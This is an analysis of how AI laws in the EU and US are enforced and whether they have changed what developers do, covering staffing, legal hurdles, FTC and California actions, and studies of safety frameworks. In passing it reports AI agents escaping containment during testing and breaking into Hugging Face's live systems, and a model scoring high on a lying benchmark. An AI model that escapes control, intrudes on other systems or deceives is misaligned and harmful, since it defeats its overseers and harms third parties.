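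Checking whether companies follow the rules takes skilled staff. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 people in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If those two teams divided their time equally among 30 companies, each company would get about two people, who also have other work. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

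The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes as a new team, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would improve supervision where the danger is probably greatest, but other providers would have little reason to expect scrutiny.

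Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times a civil servant's salary, which makes it harder for regulators to hire them. If closing the gap took an extra €300,000 a year for each of 40 specialists, it would cost €12 million a year. That is small beside the fines the Commission can impose, but public pay scales rarely allow one team to earn so much more than its colleagues. The office can instead borrow expertise from its lead scientific adviser, who comes from Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of the panel work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, but its members cannot replace full-time inspectors.

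National authorities are further behind. They enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency rules for most products whose maker did not also develop the underlying model. The ten-person firm that sells an office assistant built on somebody else's open model would answer to a national authority, not to the AI Office. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which single contact point would represent their authorities, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. The others may already have had staff working on AI, but businesses and victims there had no clear office to contact. The high-risk duties have been postponed, so these countries have more time to prepare to enforce them, which will be the largest part of their job.

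### Proving that a company broke the law

Officials may know exactly what an agent did and still be unable to prove a breach. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say it therefore does not cover the escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers them.

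The Commission has counterarguments. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and breaking into another company's live systems is hard to describe as a closed experiment. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. If the model was already on sale when it escaped from a test, the company would find it even harder to rely on the exclusion. No court has ruled on these questions. The Commission would also have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it would need to know what safeguards the company had and what warnings it had received.

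California's SB 53 raises a different problem because it requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, which gives them a reason to make vague promises. If a developer promises that staff will review every agent's activity within 24 hours, the state can use the logs to prove a breach, which would be much harder if the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

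### Enforcement in the United States

Federal officials have turned to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

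The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a new AI law. If a company advertised its agents as safely contained and knew that they were not, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally seeks an order that binds the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The investigation is therefore more likely to produce new duties for OpenAI and Anthropic than a large fine.

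California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and calls it a "public nuisance".

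Deception and public nuisance law are much older than frontier AI law and may give the state more options. SB 53's duties apply in addition to those in other laws, so its $1 million cap does not limit what the state can seek under those laws. A court that finds a public nuisance can also order a company to end it, which could mean requiring the company to contain its agents better. Bonta still has to prove the allegations, and a judge may doubt that public nuisance, which developed around hazards such as pollution, applies to an AI test.

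No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January, and the fines for some breaches will be small. A large developer that does not file its disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

### Companies with no assets in reach

All of these penalties depend on the authority being able to collect them. Suppose a foreign developer with no office, staff or bank account in the EU publishes an open-weight model that breaks the AI Act. The Commission could fine it €15 million, but would need help from the courts of the developer's own country to get the money, and that country may refuse. If the developer earns nothing in the EU, losing access to the market would do it little harm. Non-EU providers may have to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact, but the representative may not have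 any money to seize.

As with any open model, European authorities could still pressure the sites that host it and the companies that build products on it, but that would not penalize the developer.

Large American developers, by contrast, sell to European businesses and have contracts there, so ignoring a fine would put that income at risk. Enforcement therefore works best against the companies that depend most on the market, which are not always the ones with the weakest safeguards.

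### Changing conduct before a fine

Fines are a poor measure of enforcement if companies change their behavior to avoid being fined. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. The European Commission opened a case against X within months and later pursued TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously.

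Under the AI Act, a provider under investigation can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Both sides avoid years in court, and the public gets the safeguard sooner. But vague commitments would let a company end an investigation while changing little.

California obtained promises from OpenAI in this way before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI needed the attorney general's cooperation to change its corporate structure. After investigating for about a year and a half, he announced concessions from the company, including promises to prioritize safety and stay in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents these concessions as a success. A year later he sued OpenAI over safety, so the safety promise did not resolve the issue, though it may have led to changes inside the company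 that outsiders cannot see.

Threats may also have helped the EU get access to models. ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, five weeks after the Commission's powers began. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June, perhaps because it knew compulsory powers were coming, or because it wanted European help finding weaknesses the model could exploit.

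A threat works only as long as companies think officials might carry it out. On 11 September Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models. A recall would be politically difficult. After Google's fine in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Touzet thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years. If American developers conclude that the Commission wants to avoid a dispute with Washington, they will consider a large fine unlikely, even though the law allows one.

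## Has regulation changed what developers do?

No fines under the EU AI Act or SB 53 are publicly known yet, so these laws could have had an effect so far only if companies changed their conduct to comply or to avoid a later penalty.

A change that follows a law might have happened anyway, so researchers compare companies or places the law covers with others it does not. Suppose the share of covered developers publishing a safety report with each model rises from 60% to 90% after a law takes effect, while the share among other developers rises from 50% to 70%. The covered group gained 30 points and the others gained 20, so the law's effect is about 10 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

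The method is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are few of them, most of the American ones do business in both California and the EU, and they had months to prepare before the duties began. A published report is also evidence only of disclosure. To show a change in conduct, a researcher would need to know that a company ran a test it would otherwise have skipped, delayed a release, or trained a model differently.

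### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

The number of companies with safety frameworks has not risen since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Some companies may have written theirs with the coming laws in mind, but the practice began as a voluntary commitment.

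The laws may have had more effect on what the frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published none. This is consistent with the laws having had an effect, but the five companies already had frameworks and would probably have revised them at some point.

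To see how such revisions changed what companies promised, Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven companies, tracing each commitment from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, when a commitment applied, how strongly it bound the company, or what happened if a model crossed a danger threshold. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 commitments, and including these lowers the share to just under half.

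SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. They could not for 60% of material changes in three revisions before the law took effect, and for 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign that it improved. The figures depend on a strict standard, since the company's account often named the general type of commitment that had changed. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

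Anthropic's response to SB 53 is easier to trace. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate compliance document instead of relying on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which objects that the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the older policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The company said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

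Anthropic's compliance document may contain the kind of vague promises that SB 53 encourages. The law changed the company's paperwork, but that does not mean it made the company's models safer.

### What the scorecards measure

Other studies have scored companies on a wider range of practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured what companies disclose about their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept promises made to the Biden administration.

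| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 | 9 companies | Seven experts graded safety practices using 37 indicators | Best grade C+; three companies failed |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | 13 companies | 100 indicators of transparency | Average 41 out of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria from risk management | Median 18%; best 34% |
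| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators based on eight promises | Average 53% |

The Future of Life Institute's index is the only one of these with evidence from after SB 53 took effect. Among the eight companies it had also graded the previous winter, Meta's grade rose, the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so some companies may have received lower grades without becoming less careful.

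The transparency index fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Some companies did disclose less, however. For example, AI21 Labs published its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

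Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that did not. But the index assessed the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, two months before the Code came out. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign. The scores are more useful as a baseline for measuring the law's later effects.

Studies of written promises also provide little evidence of what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. They scored only what the documents promised, so a careful company with a vague framework would get a low score.

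Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only if its publications showed that it had kept a promise. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, and others may have kept their security measures secret. The promises did not require companies to publish proof, so a low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without documenting it. The study also did not estimate what the companies would have done without the promises.

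### Signatures and model pages

Euronews reported in August 2025 that the EU's Code of Practice had 26 early signatories (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 signatories to the whole code. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not among them.

Meta refused to sign that code but later signed a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same legal duties.

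People who publish open models have reacted less visibly. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Only 1,394, or 0.03%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Most of these mentions were statements that the material complied with the Act, or that users were responsible for complying, with no explanation of how.

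That percentage does not measure compliance, because many of these publishers have no duties under the Act, and those that do can comply without naming it. The search ended a month after the Commission gained its power to fine, so the full response may come later. Some publishers had misunderstood the law. One claimed that its model could not be general-purpose because it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

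Documentation is common even where these laws rarely apply. Of the 500 popular open models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a description page, and 376 of those pages had safety information. Most of these models fall well below the thresholds for frontier developers. A company that publishes a model report after a law takes effect may therefore be continuing an existing practice.

Training data is a harder test, because companies were already especially secretive about it. The EU now requires providers to publish a summary, and California has required makers of generative AI to disclose information about their data since January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that companies may rationally choose not to comply, because disclosure could expose them to copyright or privacy claims, while the California law that would apply caps penalties at $2,500 per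 violation. A short summary may also meet the requirement without showing an author whether a company used their book.

### Training and release decisions

There is much less evidence that the new laws have changed which models companies train or release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as securing "disclosure of intent". A company can disclose its intentions and still release much the same models.

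SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's own framework had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. The law may have led OpenAI to explain itself more fully or take other precautions, but outsiders cannot tell what it would have done without the law.

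In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied in more than 50% of cases on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. The score alone is not enough to tell whether that result came from safer training, a favourable way of running the test, or chance.

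The suspension of Fable 5 and chip controls suggest that direct government orders have had clearer effects than general duties. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own standards.

The best-documented effect of law on training data comes from copyright. According to a 2025 ruling by a US federal court, Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, later became wary for legal reasons of training on them, and then bought and scanned printed books. The judge held that training on the lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Copyright law is far older than the AI Act, and it exposed the company to a much larger loss than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

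### Three analogies from other rules

Researchers have better evidence on some related rules, though none of these rules regulated the training of frontier models.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have a recent independent bias audit before using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

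Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may not use one at all. The study shows how little disclosure the law produced, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether hiring became fairer. The city's checks also missed possible violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

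Frontier developers are fewer and easier to find than employers, and compute thresholds make it harder for them to argue that a law does not cover them. But they have similar discretion over whether a change to a framework is "material" or an incident is serious enough to report, so visible compliance could again be a poor guide to what they actually do.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is an example closer to frontier AI. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked access from Italy. The authority then listed what OpenAI had to change. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after expanding its privacy information, asking users to confirm their age, and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training. The same week, it gave users worldwide a setting to keep their chats out of training.

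The order almost certainly caused at least some of these changes, because they matched specific demands and came within a month. The changes did not require OpenAI to retrain its model. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied the ban's effect on users by comparing the output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also increased, so some people probably kept using ChatGPT.

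The Italian case suggests that regulators can get a developer to change a hosted product quickly when they can block the product and have a specific list of demands. It is weaker evidence about open models that people run on their own computers, or about demands that would require new training.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is an example of a broad law that may have hurt smaller companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, about a third of apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Because the store serves customers worldwide, the study mainly compared the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could account for part of the fall.

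Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) made a stronger comparison using a cloud provider's records. Two years after the regulation took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms, after accounting for earlier differences between them. This change in conduct suggests that rules on what companies may do with data could affect AI training, though a duty to publish a summary of the data is much weaker. The fall in new apps is better evidence about small firms that adapt open models than about frontier developers, which can afford lawyers and would lose large revenues by leaving Europe.

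### Rules that reached open image models

Stability AI withdrew two of its older open image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in 2026. The company gave this reason, along with wanting to simplify its range of models, in a Hugging Face discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found. The models dated from 2022 and newer ones had replaced them, so the company lost little by withdrawing them, and existing copies still worked.

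Tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent are a harder test of regulation. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Someone with a home computer could make one from as few as 20 pictures of the person.

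Many of them were on Civitai, the best-known site for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models and images depicting real people. It cited pressure from payment companies as well as the EU AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new US law against publishing intimate images without consent. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, another site that hosts models.

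Finished websites and apps are easier targets. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or stopped serving California, though any that only blocked California may still serve users elsewhere. A July 2025 analysis by the publication Indicator still found 85 such sites, with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Neither source estimated what traffic would have been without the lawsuit.

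A large company can respond faster. In January 2026, xAI and its social network X took about two weeks to restrict a Grok feature that users had used to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Regulators in several countries were investigating or threatening action, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Weeks later, Reuters reporters could still obtain such images in some tests. Public outrage and the threat to X's business may have contributed as much as the law to the restrictions, but these pressures came too close together to separate their effects.

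The EU's own ban on AI systems that make such images has applied only since 2 December 2026, so its effects can't be measured yet. To judge it, researchers would need to track how many of these tools Europeans can still reach, how much traffic moves to sites that ignore EU law, and whether victims report fewer images. Counting apps removed from official stores would not be enough, because developers can build replacements on the same open model. The ban does not cover model weights on their own.

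### Other reasons to change

Business customers often want to know how a model works before they rely on it. Wan and colleagues found that the three companies ranked highest for transparency sell mainly to businesses. Ordinary demand seems to have less effect. Among the open models Chae and colleagues studied, a model's downloads had almost no connection with how much safety documentation it had. Documentation varied by developer, which suggests that company habits matter more.

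Reputation can discourage very poor practice without rewarding the best. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a top one. In 2025, several insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. That gives customers a reason to demand safer products, but it doesn't show that any developer has changed a product in response.

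Developers often face lawsuits and official pressure at the same time. Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. By then, families had sued over the deaths of children, the FTC had opened an inquiry, and lawmakers were proposing age limits, so the change cannot be attributed to any one of these alone.

The cause of a change is easier to identify when a binding agreement required it. OpenAI's 2025 deal with California's attorney general required its nonprofit foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano filled the post in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The agreement explains why OpenAI made an appointment, but its choice of a safety researcher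 may have had more to do with public anger over the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers may also comply with a law because it requires what they already do. CSIS found that the US state proposals that became law were mostly modest and mirrored existing practice, so high compliance with them would not show that developers had changed much.

New York may soon provide a better test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the RAISE Act requires more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53. Researchers could compare companies' frameworks from before and after 1 January 2027, looking separately at the points that only New York requires and those that both states require. If companies add detail mainly on the New York points, the law is the most likely cause. Researchers would need access to companies' internal records to check whether they also test or release models differently.
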